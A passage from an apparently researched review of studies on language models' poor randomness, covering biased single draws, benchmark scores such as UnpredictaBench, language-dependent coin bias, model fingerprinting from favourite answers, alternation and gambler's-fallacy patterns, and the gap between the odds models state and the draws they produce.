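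An even patrol would block 250 of every thousand attacks, while Gemini-3 Flash would block 34 and the other two models one each. This measure depends only on the least-inspected server, so a low score doesn't show that a model kept choosing a single answer. An agent that divided its visits evenly among three servers and ignored the fourth would block no attacks, because the attacker would target the fourth.

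The attacker needs no special knowledge of the model. If the patrol were equally likely to inspect each server, a given server would go 20 requests without an inspection only about 0.3% of the time, so a server that does is a good target. An opponent can exploit a favourite move in rock-paper-scissors in the same way. Guo, Lv and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Randomness*, found that models correctly say to play each move one third of the time, but don't do so when they play.

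### A benchmark of 448 chance events

The tests with digits and servers cover only the simplest distributions. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems from 40 distributions, 398 written by GPT-5.4 and the rest by a human annotator. Some problems name the distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different chances of failure. Others show a short Python program and ask for one possible output.

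The main score, KS@100, is the percentage of problems the model passes. For each problem, the researchers ask the model 100 times in separate calls, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning switched off. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its answers with 10,000 samples drawn from the true distribution. The model passes if the p-value is at least 0.0001.

This test is lenient, because with these sample sizes a model fails only when D exceeds about 0.22. On a fair coin, anything from about 28 to 72 heads in 100 would pass, so a model that favored one side 70:30 would pass more often than not. Even so, no language model reached 40%, while an ordinary random number generator scored 100%.

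| Model | KS@10 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 88.62% | 32.64% |
| GPT-4o | 89.03% | 23.90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.27% | 21.73% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 79.66% | 17.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.10% | 15.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.66% | 4.70% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 54.57% | 3.36% |

The results in the middle column look much better mainly because they use only ten answers per problem, which is too few to prove much. A model that always answered "heads" would pass the fair coin test with ten flips and fail it with 100. The 40% ceiling applies only when a model gives one answer per request. When Nemotron gave ten values in each reply, its score on a version of the test rose to 52%.

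Averaged over all the models, two-outcome events such as coin flips were the easiest, with a pass rate of 43%. The pass rate was 17% for equally likely whole numbers, 13% for Gaussians, and under 2% for the two hardest distributions. Even the 43% may overstate how well the models do, because if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that says "heads" on every call has a D of only 0.1 and passes. Abaskohi and colleagues wrote half of the GPT-5.4 problems with most of the probability in a narrow range and half with it spread out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9.64% of the narrow ones and 0.50% of the spread-out ones, about what one would expect from a model that keeps naming the most typical value.

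Temperature made a bigger difference here than in the study by Gu and colleagues. On the text and code problems, Nemotron averaged 5% at a temperature of 0.1, 34% at 1 and 40% at 1.2, and did no better at 1.5. Reasoning added between 1 and 3.5 points for three models and nothing for a fourth.

Some of the problems, like the prompt "Pick a Shakespeare play", never ask for a random draw. In one, one of three database replicas has answered a request, and the model is asked for "one possible output". The researchers assumed an even split between the replicas. In another, the reference distribution comes from GPT-4o's choices among three meaningless letters, so a model has to share GPT-4o's biases to pass. These oddities affect only some of the human-written problems, which make up 11% of the benchmark. Many of the GPT-5.4 problems explicitly ask for a random sample, so low scores on those are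 harder to excuse.

### Why better models don't score better

GPT-5.4 scores lower than GPT-4o, which came out almost two years earlier, and lower than Qwen-3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Size doesn't predict the result. The larger model scores higher in the Nemotron and Llama 3.1 families, but Qwen-3.5-2B outscores Qwen models many times its size, and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral scores 15% compared with 5% for Mistral Large.

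In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 tasks in which every option was equally good and told them to choose at random. The models that people rate highest in Arena, a public leaderboard based on votes, tended to spread their choices least evenly (they had the lowest entropy). With only seven models, each from a different company with different training methods, the trend could easily reflect something other than ability.

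The simplest explanation is that raters and automatic graders usually score one reply at a time, so they don't check how a model's answers are distributed. A single "heads" is as good as a single "tails". All the models in UnpredictaBench scored 100% when the test used one answer per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.76% with two answers, among the best results at that sample size, but then fell further than almost any other model as the samples grew. Developers who reward the best single answer have no reason to notice a skewed distribution, and Wagner and Abend argue that the reward itself favours concentrating on a few answers.

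Abaskohi and colleagues also favour this kind of explanation and find support for it in the base models, which a later section covers. They suggest that some large models may also do poorly because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. If similar prompts always take the same route, the answers may come out alike. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek V3.2, which came first and third, are also mixture-of-experts models.

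Ability can also help, because a model needs to understand a distribution before it can sample from it. Nemotron passed 41% of problems that named or directly described the distribution, but 26% of those that left the model to infer it. Across seven models, KS@100 correlated with scores for useful variety on two creativity benchmarks, at between 0.65 and 0.78. In strategic games, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that hints and repeated play could steer stronger models towards optimal randomisation, while weaker ones tended to stay deterministic whatever the prompt.

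Qwen-3.5-35B is an odd case that suggests a model's final answers can vary less than the numbers in its reasoning. Its final answers passed 17% of problems at 20 samples, with or without reasoning, while the numbers collected from its reasoning passed 47%. The reasoning included a fair range of values, but the model kept reporting the same one.

### The same coin in four languages

A coin doesn't care what language the request is in. Zheng and colleagues had their seven models simulate a fair toss in English, Chinese, French and Spanish, with 50 separate trials per language, a temperature of 1 and no reasoning. For two of the models, the share of heads was:

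| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 32% | 74% | 46% | 28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34% | 52% | 64% | 72% |

Qwen favoured tails in English and Spanish and heads in Chinese. Grok favoured tails in English and heads in Spanish. A fair coin gives between 18 and 32 heads in 50 flips about 97% of the time, so any share of heads from 36% to 64% is compatible with fair flipping. The differences between languages are much too large to be explained by fair flipping. Qwen's results in Chinese and Spanish are 4.6 standard errors apart, and Grok's in English and Spanish are 3.8 apart.

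Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails at least 96% of the time in English, Chinese and Spanish, but heads 90% of the time in French. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite split exactly 50:50 in Spanish but gave the same side in all 50 Chinese trials. It is therefore risky to conclude from one prompt that a model is fair. Grok's 52% in Chinese, for example, may only reflect a bias that varies by language and happens to be near the halfway point in Chinese.

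Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the models' training text in each language. That is plausible, but translation changes the words, their tokens and the usual phrases for a coin toss, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Fifty trials are enough for a coin but not for everything in this test set. They are enough to show a strong bias when Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to choose a whole number from −10 to 10, gives the same number every time in English and in Chinese. But 50 answers can't show whether a model chooses uniformly among 10,000 four-digit PINs. The paper still reports near-perfect uniformity for most models on this task and gives Qwen 0.99 on an entropy scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's own formula, 50 different PINs would score only 0.42, so the researchers must have scaled these results differently. The results can show only that the models seldom repeated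 a PIN.

### Telling models apart by their favourites

If every model has its own stable favourites, someone might be able to identify a model from a few "random" choices. This could be useful because companies often reach a model through a reseller or another go-between, who could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. Tomáš Bruckner, of the Prague University of Economics and Business, tested the idea in July 2026.

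In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The tasks included a coin flip, a random number from 1 to 100, and a random letter, colour, animal and city. Each model answered all 40 prompts 30 times, or 15 times if it was expensive, with reasoning switched off. The census collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

In the median case, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies and the entropy was 1 bit. Thirty answers can have at most 4.9 bits of entropy, so even a perfect sampler would average slightly less than that on the 1-to-100 task, not the theoretical 6.64 bits. The shortfall is still large. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times when asked in English. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57. The language of the request matters here too. According to *GPT-5.4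 Behavioral Fingerprint*, a vendor's page that reproduces some of Bruckner's data, GPT-5.4 chose 57 in 24 of 30 Chinese requests and 47 in 16 of 30 requests in what appears to be the English set.

If a service stored one reply and sent it again, the model's answers would look less varied than they are. Bruckner checked for this by looking at response times. Of 2,040 sets of requests in which every answer was the same, 14 came back unusually fast, but none was fast enough to suggest a stored reply.

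To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is the entropy in bits. Suppose one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The average of the two distributions gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The models' separate entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. Bruckner averages this divergence over all the prompts. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models.

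An auditor can then accept a seller's claim if the distance from a trusted copy of the model falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer substitutes but rejects more honest sellers. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight prompts (about 120 requests) and 23.3% with one. Guessing a model's family from its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

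The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Their answers were 0.141 apart, about the distance between two halves of the same model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The method can mislead. Answers from an Nvidia model openly built on Llama 3.3 were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's, presumably because heavy post-training had changed which answers it gave most often.

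An error rate of 7.3% is too high to judge any one service by. If one service in 20 were a fake, the test would flag about three honest services for every two fakes. The rate also comes from comparing answers collected in the same run. Among 34 pairs of providers that supposedly served the same model, ten differed by more than some pairs of unrelated models do. Some of those providers may have altered the model, but ordinary software differences could have the same effect. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning can't be switched off, including OpenAI's o-series, and didn't test whether models keep the same favourite answers for months.

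*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes another identification method, based on how many tokens a service counts in a prompt. It was perfect on the models used to develop it but detected only half of the related pairs among the held-out models it could measure. Bruckner registered his analysis plan in advance, which gives some protection against this problem, but he took the 7.3% from the same trials he used to set the threshold.

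A model's favourites may also depend on how it is set up. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses pseudo-random sequences to identify a particular installation of a model, including its standing instructions, sampling settings and any compression of its weights. An honest seller who changed one of these could therefore end up with different favourite numbers.

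## Sequences of flips in one conversation

A user who asks an assistant to flip a coin and then types "again" will often get heads followed by tails. In one informal test, five assistants all did this, even in fresh chats, though this evidence is only anecdotal. A sequence is a different test from separate requests because the first result is part of the text the model continues, so the model can balance the second against it. The totals may then look fair although the flips aren't independent.

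In the server patrol example, an agent that inspected servers A, B, C and D in a fixed cycle would visit each one 25% of the time, the best possible score on a measure of frequency alone. But an attacker who had noticed the cycle would succeed every time. Testers therefore have to check the order of the results as well as the totals. They usually count alternations, where a flip differs from the one before it, and runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same result.

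### Eight flips at a time

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 to flip 20 coins in a single reply. The researchers then split the replies into overlapping windows of eight flips to compare them with earlier experiments on people.

Eight flips contain seven neighbouring pairs. With a fair coin, each pair differs half of the time, so the expected number of alternations is 7 × ½ = 3.5. Most of the models averaged about 5, even at high temperatures. The sequence H T H H T H T T, for example, has five alternations, although its four heads and four tails match the average for a fair coin. One such sequence is not enough to show bias, because a fair coin gives five or more alternations in 23% of sets of eight flips, but a fair coin would rarely average 5 over many sequences.

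Five alternations out of seven is 71%. People asked to invent coin flips alternate about 60% of the time. The table shows what these rates would mean if each flip depended only on the one before it.

| | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation rate | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| Alternations in eight flips | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Chance of a run of four or more in 20 flips | 77% | 54% | 26% |
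| Best Brier score when predicting the next flip | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Long runs are the easiest thing to get wrong when inventing coin flips. Most sequences of 20 real flips contain a run of at least four identical results, but the models produced too few long runs and hardly ever wrote three heads in a row. Only GPT-3.5 differed, producing some runs of five or more.

The bottom row of the table shows how predictable the sequences were. Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a simple statistical model to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven, and a lower score means better predictions. The best published score on human sequences is slightly above 0.24, close to what the alternation rate alone would give. Most of the language models were easier to predict than people. The small version of Llama 3 scored 0.149, while the small version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.248, which made it almost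 as unpredictable as a fair coin.

Some patterns don't show up in the alternation rate. Llama 3, for example, began 638 of its 655 sequences with H T H H, which a fair coin would do about once in 16 sequences. When asked to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, every model tested alternated more than it did with coins, and Llama 3.1 alternated 80% of the time. In a real trial, a doctor who could guess the next assignment that often could use that guess to choose which patient to enrol next.

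### The first flip

Over 94% of the sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of those that people produce. People start with heads 87% of the time when the instructions mention heads first, and 67% of the time when tails is mentioned first. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested the same change in wording on the models, at a temperature of 1.5.

| Model | Starts with heads, heads named first | Starts with heads, tails named first |
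|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen | 47% | 91% |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly reacted as people do. Qwen and Llama 3 moved strongly the other way, towards the side named last. These figures are less precise than the study's other results because many replies at this temperature contained no usable sequence, including about 80% of those from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1. Still, a difference as large as Qwen's is hard to reconcile with models simply copying the human habit.

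### A thousand draws in one reply

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 15 distributions, from a coin with 70:30 odds and the bell curve to less common ones such as the Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. Each model drew 1,000 samples from each distribution twice, once from a single prompt asking for all 1,000 numbers and once from 1,000 separate requests for one number each. A model passed if a chi-square or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value above 0.01.

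In a single reply, GPT-4o passed six of the 15 distributions, Kimi-K2 passed three, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B passed two each. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout passed one each, and Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 3.3 passed none. The median pass rate was 7%, and the 11 models together passed 18 of 165 tests. With separate requests, they passed only one of 165, when Llama 4 Scout passed the 70:30 coin.

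The tests are strict. With 1,000 samples, a model fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test if the gap D exceeds about 0.07, whereas UnpredictaBench allows a gap of up to about 0.22. But the distances also differ between single replies and separate requests. When GPT-4o drew decimals between 0 and 1, its Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution was 0.02 in a single reply and 0.16 over separate requests. Always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25.

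Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model has access to its earlier answers. Separate requests all draw from the same skewed distribution, so collecting more answers only measures the skew more precisely. In a long reply, each number can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can make up for values it has underused. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, the samples got closer to the target as the requested list grew from 50 numbers, but past 1,000 they drifted away again. The researchers attribute this drift to small errors that accumulate as the model builds on its own output. Accumulated errors can't explain the slight worsening they also saw with separate requests, because the model has no access to its other answers there.

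Passing doesn't show that the draws were independent, because both tests ignore the order of the samples. A list that repeated seven 1s and three 0s a hundred times would pass the coin test perfectly. GPT-4o may also have balanced its 1s and 0s, though not necessarily in such a regular order. Its share of 1s in the coin list was within 0.0001 of the reference share, while 1,000 independent flips would typically miss by about 0.01. With only one list, though, the close match could also be luck.

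Zhao and colleagues also gave six of the models practical tasks, using separate requests. A model had no access to its earlier choices, so it could follow instructions to spread them evenly only by choosing at random each time. For 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, each model was told to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them at C and 4.5% at A. The models also wrote descriptions of people in coats, with instructions to make seven colours equally likely. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

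### Showing a model its earlier draws

When a model writes a long list in one reply, it can see its earlier draws, but the list format may also encourage variety, since 1,000 identical numbers would look wrong to almost anyone. To isolate the effect of seeing earlier draws, Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time and included all its previous draws in each prompt. The totals for the ten digits became reasonably even, although they had been badly skewed without the previous draws. Draws from the bell curve improved but still didn't fit, and Qwen3-32B struggled even with the digits.

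Gemini's totals were even, but its draws were not independent. It avoided digits it had drawn recently, which produced a negative correlation between draws up to about ten places apart. In one of the paper's examples, with 60 earlier draws, the first ten draws include every digit exactly once, and so do the next ten. Ten independent digits are all different about once in 2,756 tries, and two such sets in a row would come up about once in 7.6 million. None of the example's 59 neighbouring pairs is a repeat, although about six would be expected by chance.

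Gemini treated the list as irrelevant in its reasoning for the next draw and chose 1, but its final answer was 4, one of the two digits missing from the last ten draws.

When the prompt showed only the most recent draw, the digit totals were heavily skewed again, and the model tended to alternate between 7 and either 1 or 2. Asking for 1,024 digits in one reply sometimes gave fairly even totals, but the model often lost count, and some replies repeated the same pattern every ten values. The first values were also biased across replies, so taking only the first number from each list would help little.

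The newest models behave in much the same way. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six of them two letters and a probability for one of the letters, and had them choose ten times in a row after reasoning about each choice. Some sequences included a record of the earlier choices and others didn't. With the probability set at one half, the share of choices that went to the named letter was:

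| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |

All the models except Nemotron ended up close to an even split, but they did it by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, so each choice was usually predictable from the one before. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

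Odds of one in three are a harder test, because a model can't match them by switching back and forth. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead filled a quota of the less likely letter. Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and almost never chose it first. The three commercial models mostly kept choosing the more likely letter. Across all the uneven odds, Claude Haiku 5.5 picked the less likely letter five times in 960 choices, when about 166 were expected. Foster ran only 12 sequences per setting for the commercial models, but these differences are too large to be explained by the small sample.

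### The gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after several heads in a row, tails is due. With a fair coin, the chance of tails is still one half. In a related bias, people rate sequences with alternation rates between 0.6 and 0.7 as more random than those with a rate of 0.5, according to *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series*. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* reports that people who make up ten flips produce five heads and five tails more often than chance would.

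Models resemble people in all of this, and an early study, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), tried to describe both with one formula. When asked for flips of a coin with stated odds, OpenAI's models produced roughly the right share of tails, but their sequences varied too little and avoided long runs. The study compared these sequences with those of a forecaster who remembers only the last few flips and tries to offset any departure from the stated odds. If the coin is fair and three of the last four flips were heads, the forecaster sets the chance of heads on the next flip at 2 × 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25. With a memory of just one flip, the same rule gives strict alternation.

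The same formula can fit both biases even if their causes differ. One explanation for the human bias is that people see only short stretches of random events. In a long series of flips, H H H H and H H H T are equally common. But H H H H tends to cluster, since a run of five heads contains it twice, so more short stretches don't contain it. In 20 flips, H H H H is missing 52% of the time and H H H T only 25%. A person with a limited memory could reasonably conclude that a run of heads tends to end. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation experimentally in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*.

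A language model has no such limit when it writes 20 flips, because its context includes every earlier flip. It could still have learned the bias from text that people wrote. Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for coin-flip sequences in samples of training text and found almost none. The few strings of H and T they found, mostly in computer code, tended to repeat H rather than alternate. The models also continued their own sequences differently each time, whereas they would have continued memorised ones the same way. This makes copying unlikely, but a model could have learned a more general idea of what random things look like from stories, worked examples or human feedback. The researchers say they didn't separate the effects of training text from those of post-training, so the source of the bias is still unknown.

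Some of their results don't fit a human-like bias well. When the flips were written without spaces, the alternation rate of the small Llama 3 fell from 65% to 38%, so it went from too many alternations to too few. The researchers also measured the probability of heads after a given history. The gambler's fallacy should push this probability below 0.5 after heads and above 0.5 after tails.

| Flips so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
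|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.366 | 0.001 | 0.493 | 0.615 | 0.548 |
| H H | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.719 |
| H H H H | 0.571 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.267 |
| T | 0.605 | 0.996 | 0.446 | 0.510 | 0.570 |
| T T | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.376 | 0.352 | 0.696 |
| T T T T | 0.530 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 0.473 | 0.210 |

GPT-4 fits the pattern almost perfectly, and GPT-3.5 fits it for short runs. But both Llama models favoured another head after four heads, and Gemma leaned towards another tail after four tails. This may be because these models treated a long run as a sequence to continue.

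Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't show that a model holds the gambler's belief. Gemini, for example, kept avoiding repeated digits even though its reasoning correctly described the draws as independent. *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?* concludes that explicit belief in the fallacy may be much rarer among people than usually assumed, and that alternation rates alone can't establish a bias.

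## Correct descriptions, wrong draws

In the digit test, Gemini's reasoning described the draws as independent, but its answers avoided repeats. The same mismatch appears in much simpler tests that ask one model for both the odds and a draw. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a choice between A, with a probability of 70%, and B, with 30%. When they asked for the distribution, the model gave 0.70 and 0.30. When they asked for one outcome per call, it answered A in all 200 calls. Sampling at the stated odds would produce B about 60 times in 200 draws, and the chance of never drawing B is about 1 in 10³¹.

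### What the stated odds change

GPT-4o doesn't just answer A whatever the odds are. When Jang and colleagues reversed the odds, giving B a 70% chance, the model switched to B. But it answered B in all 200 calls, when matching the odds would have meant about 140.

Another target made 1 and 5 equally likely and ruled out 2, 3 and 4. The model answered 1 every time, so it avoided the forbidden numbers, but the instruction to make 1 and 5 equally likely had no effect. Each answer can avoid 2, 3 and 4 on its own, but an even split is only possible across many answers.

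Stating the 70:30 odds in the prompt moved the model's token probabilities further from those odds. The correct gap between the logits of A and B is 0.85. The gap was 6.5, or about 665 to 1, without any odds in the prompt, and grew to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1, with them.

### Ten prompts, five targets

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: the 70:30 choice, a fair coin, an even choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. With eight of the prompts, the model is meant to give one draw per call. With the other two, it is meant to give the distribution, either as a list of 20 examples or as a probability for each option. The table gives total variation distances from the target, with an added row for a model that always names the most likely option.

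| Prompt | 70:30 choice | Fair coin | Even choice, 1 to 5 | Mean of all five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a draw | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.743 | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's earlier skew | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.655 | 0.47 |
| Apology from the user for unclear instructions | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.685 | 0.48 |
| Skew and target described in the third person | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.50 |
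| Explicit warning about collapse | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.52 |
| Twenty correctly distributed examples shown first | 0.300 | 0.485 | 0.650 | 0.50 |
| Steps to follow silently | 0.300 | 0.110 | 0.700 | 0.43 |
| Sampling procedure to write out | 0.300 | 0.435 | 0.700 | 0.48 |
| List of 20 examples | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| Probability for each option | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| Always the likeliest option | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.54 |

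The plain request did barely better than always naming the most likely option. A few corrections helped on one target, but none helped reliably. The warning about collapse improved results on the 70:30 choice but worsened them on both uneven five-way targets, because the model moved to less likely options.

The 0.03 for stated probabilities may not reflect any error by the model. To score that prompt, the researchers used an ordinary random number generator to draw 200 samples from the probabilities the model stated. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, 200 draws would miss these five targets by about 0.04 on average.

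Jang and colleagues count the model's lists of 20 outcomes as descriptions of the distribution rather than as 20 draws, because the model was using the outcomes to illustrate the distribution. They compared ten lists for each target and found almost the same order every time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.966. For the fair coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. For one uneven target, it grouped equal values together in roughly the right proportions.

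They also varied the length of the list. A list of one entry is a single draw, and the error was as large as before, with a distance of 0.30 on the 70:30 choice and 0.45 on the coin. With two entries, the distances fell to 0.06 and 0.00. Rounding explains some of the error that remains in short lists. Five entries can't be split 70:30, and the nearest possible splits miss by 0.10, close to the measured distance of 0.09.

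Five other models showed the same split, though not always as severely. Their lists were always within 0.05 of the target, but their single draws missed it by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests.

| Model | Single draws, fair coin | Single draws, 70:30 choice | Single draws, mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.055 | 0.295 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.455 | 0.300 | 0.39 |
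| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.140 | 0.47 |

Gemini 3 Flash's coin flips were close to fair, but on the 70:30 choice it gave the more likely option almost every time. Its result on the coin therefore doesn't mean it can follow odds in general.

### Simulated survey respondents

To simulate a survey, researchers describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and add up the answers from many such personas. Jang and colleagues tested this method on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. They used 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o's combined answers missed the real distributions by 0.46 on average. When they instead asked the model once per question how Americans had answered, it missed by 0.22.

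The model answered too consistently when given the same persona. In a test of 100 combinations of persona and question, each repeated 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. Real people who share all six of a persona's characteristics still disagree, and the simulated survey loses most of that disagreement.

Unrepresentative personas could also have caused the poor result, so the researchers repeated the test with personas copied from people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.48, no better than before. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its description was more accurate than the personas, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

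Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern with older models. They first told models the odds of a biased coin. The models' token probabilities were far from those odds, while their stated odds and sequences of 30 flips were much closer. On three sets of opinion questions, GPT-4 missed the distribution of human answers by 0.229 when it stated the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote 30 answers in a row and 0.550 when they read its token probabilities. The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which would have missed by 0.363.

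Meister and colleagues define a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" as the extra error of the 30-answer sequence relative to the stated distribution. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. These percentages probably overstate the failure, because 30 answers are a small sample, and even 30 perfect draws from the real distributions would miss by 0.115. Small sample size does not explain the error in the token probabilities.

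A similar gap appears with social behaviour. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares how well models judge known social effects with how well they reproduce them in simulations. Every model did better at judging. The best one, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for judging and 0.453 for simulation.

### Questions answered and sentences completed

In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the prompt usually contains the odds, so the model can describe them by copying. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues set problems in which the model often has to work out the odds. They posed each problem once as a multiple-choice question and once as a passage that stops just before the outcome. For a four-sided die, the model answers the multiple-choice question by picking the probability of a 1 from five fractions. The passage describes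 the die and someone casting it, then ends with "The die lands on face number". The researchers then read the token probability of each possible next number.

The researchers wrote roughly 1,300 such problems and tested ten models with downloadable weights, the newest from 2025. Most of the problems involve one to three dice, each with four to twelve faces. Others involve fair or biased coins, a choice between labelled options, or medical statistics. To compare the two formats, they counted a completion as correct if the model's most probable outcome was also the most likely one in reality. This standard is lenient because it tests the model as a predictor, not as a simulator.

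With a single set of coin flips, most models passed in both the multiple-choice and completion formats. For two fair coins, for example, the most likely result is one head, with a probability of 1/2. When the story also included an earlier set of flips, most models still answered the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their completions got much worse. This happened whether the models had to give the total for both sets, which depends on the earlier result, or the result of only the new flips, which doesn't.

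The models had similar trouble when given partial information about a die roll. When the clues left only one possible result, as with an even number smaller than 3, every model completed the passage correctly. When several results remained possible, the models often favoured an unlikely one, although they usually answered the matching question correctly.

The clearest evidence that unrelated events affect a model's probabilities comes from a test of Llama 3.3 70B with a fair six-sided die. In a passage with one roll, its probabilities were nearly even across the six faces. When the passage mentioned an earlier roll, the model became more likely to repeat some numbers and less likely to repeat others. The other models behaved similarly. The nearly even probabilities for a single roll are an exception to the collapse seen elsewhere, such as when GPT-4.1 strongly favoured "4" after being asked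 to roll a fair die. Models may respond differently when completing a story than when carrying out a request, but the two tests also used different models, so they can't show whether this explains the difference.

The names of the options had an effect too. With two equally likely options called A and B, the ten models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. With six options, they gave A between 0.24 and 0.79, where the correct value is 0.167.

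### A diagnosis that needs no dice

The medical problems give the rates of three conditions in two groups of hospital workers. In one example, 18% of the workers are on surgical wards, where 8% have burnout and 13% have anxiety. Among the rest, 16% have burnout and 10% have anxiety. Sam works in the hospital, but the text doesn't reveal where. The overall rates are:

- Burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%
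- Anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%

Depression, the third condition, is rarer than both. When asked for the probability that Sam has anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B assigned 99.96% probability to the correct option, "11%". When Mondal and colleagues gave it a partial answer to complete, ending "Sam is most likely to suffer from", it assigned 99.08% probability to anxiety. In the text that followed, the model correctly calculated rates of 10.54% for anxiety and 14.56% for the more common condition, but still wrote that anxiety had the highest rate. Across 200 such problems, models generally answered the questions correctly but rarely completed the passage with the most likely condition.

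Unlike a coin flip, "most likely" has a single right answer, so the model should put all its probability on burnout. Answering the question requires only one rate, and 11% is the only option between the two rates for anxiety in the text. Continuing the passage requires comparing three rates, and the model has to commit to an answer before it can write out any arithmetic. The example shows that a model can answer one question about the odds correctly and still fail to continue a passage sensibly. It is weaker evidence about whether models can compare rates when they calculate first.

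### Judging a sample and producing one

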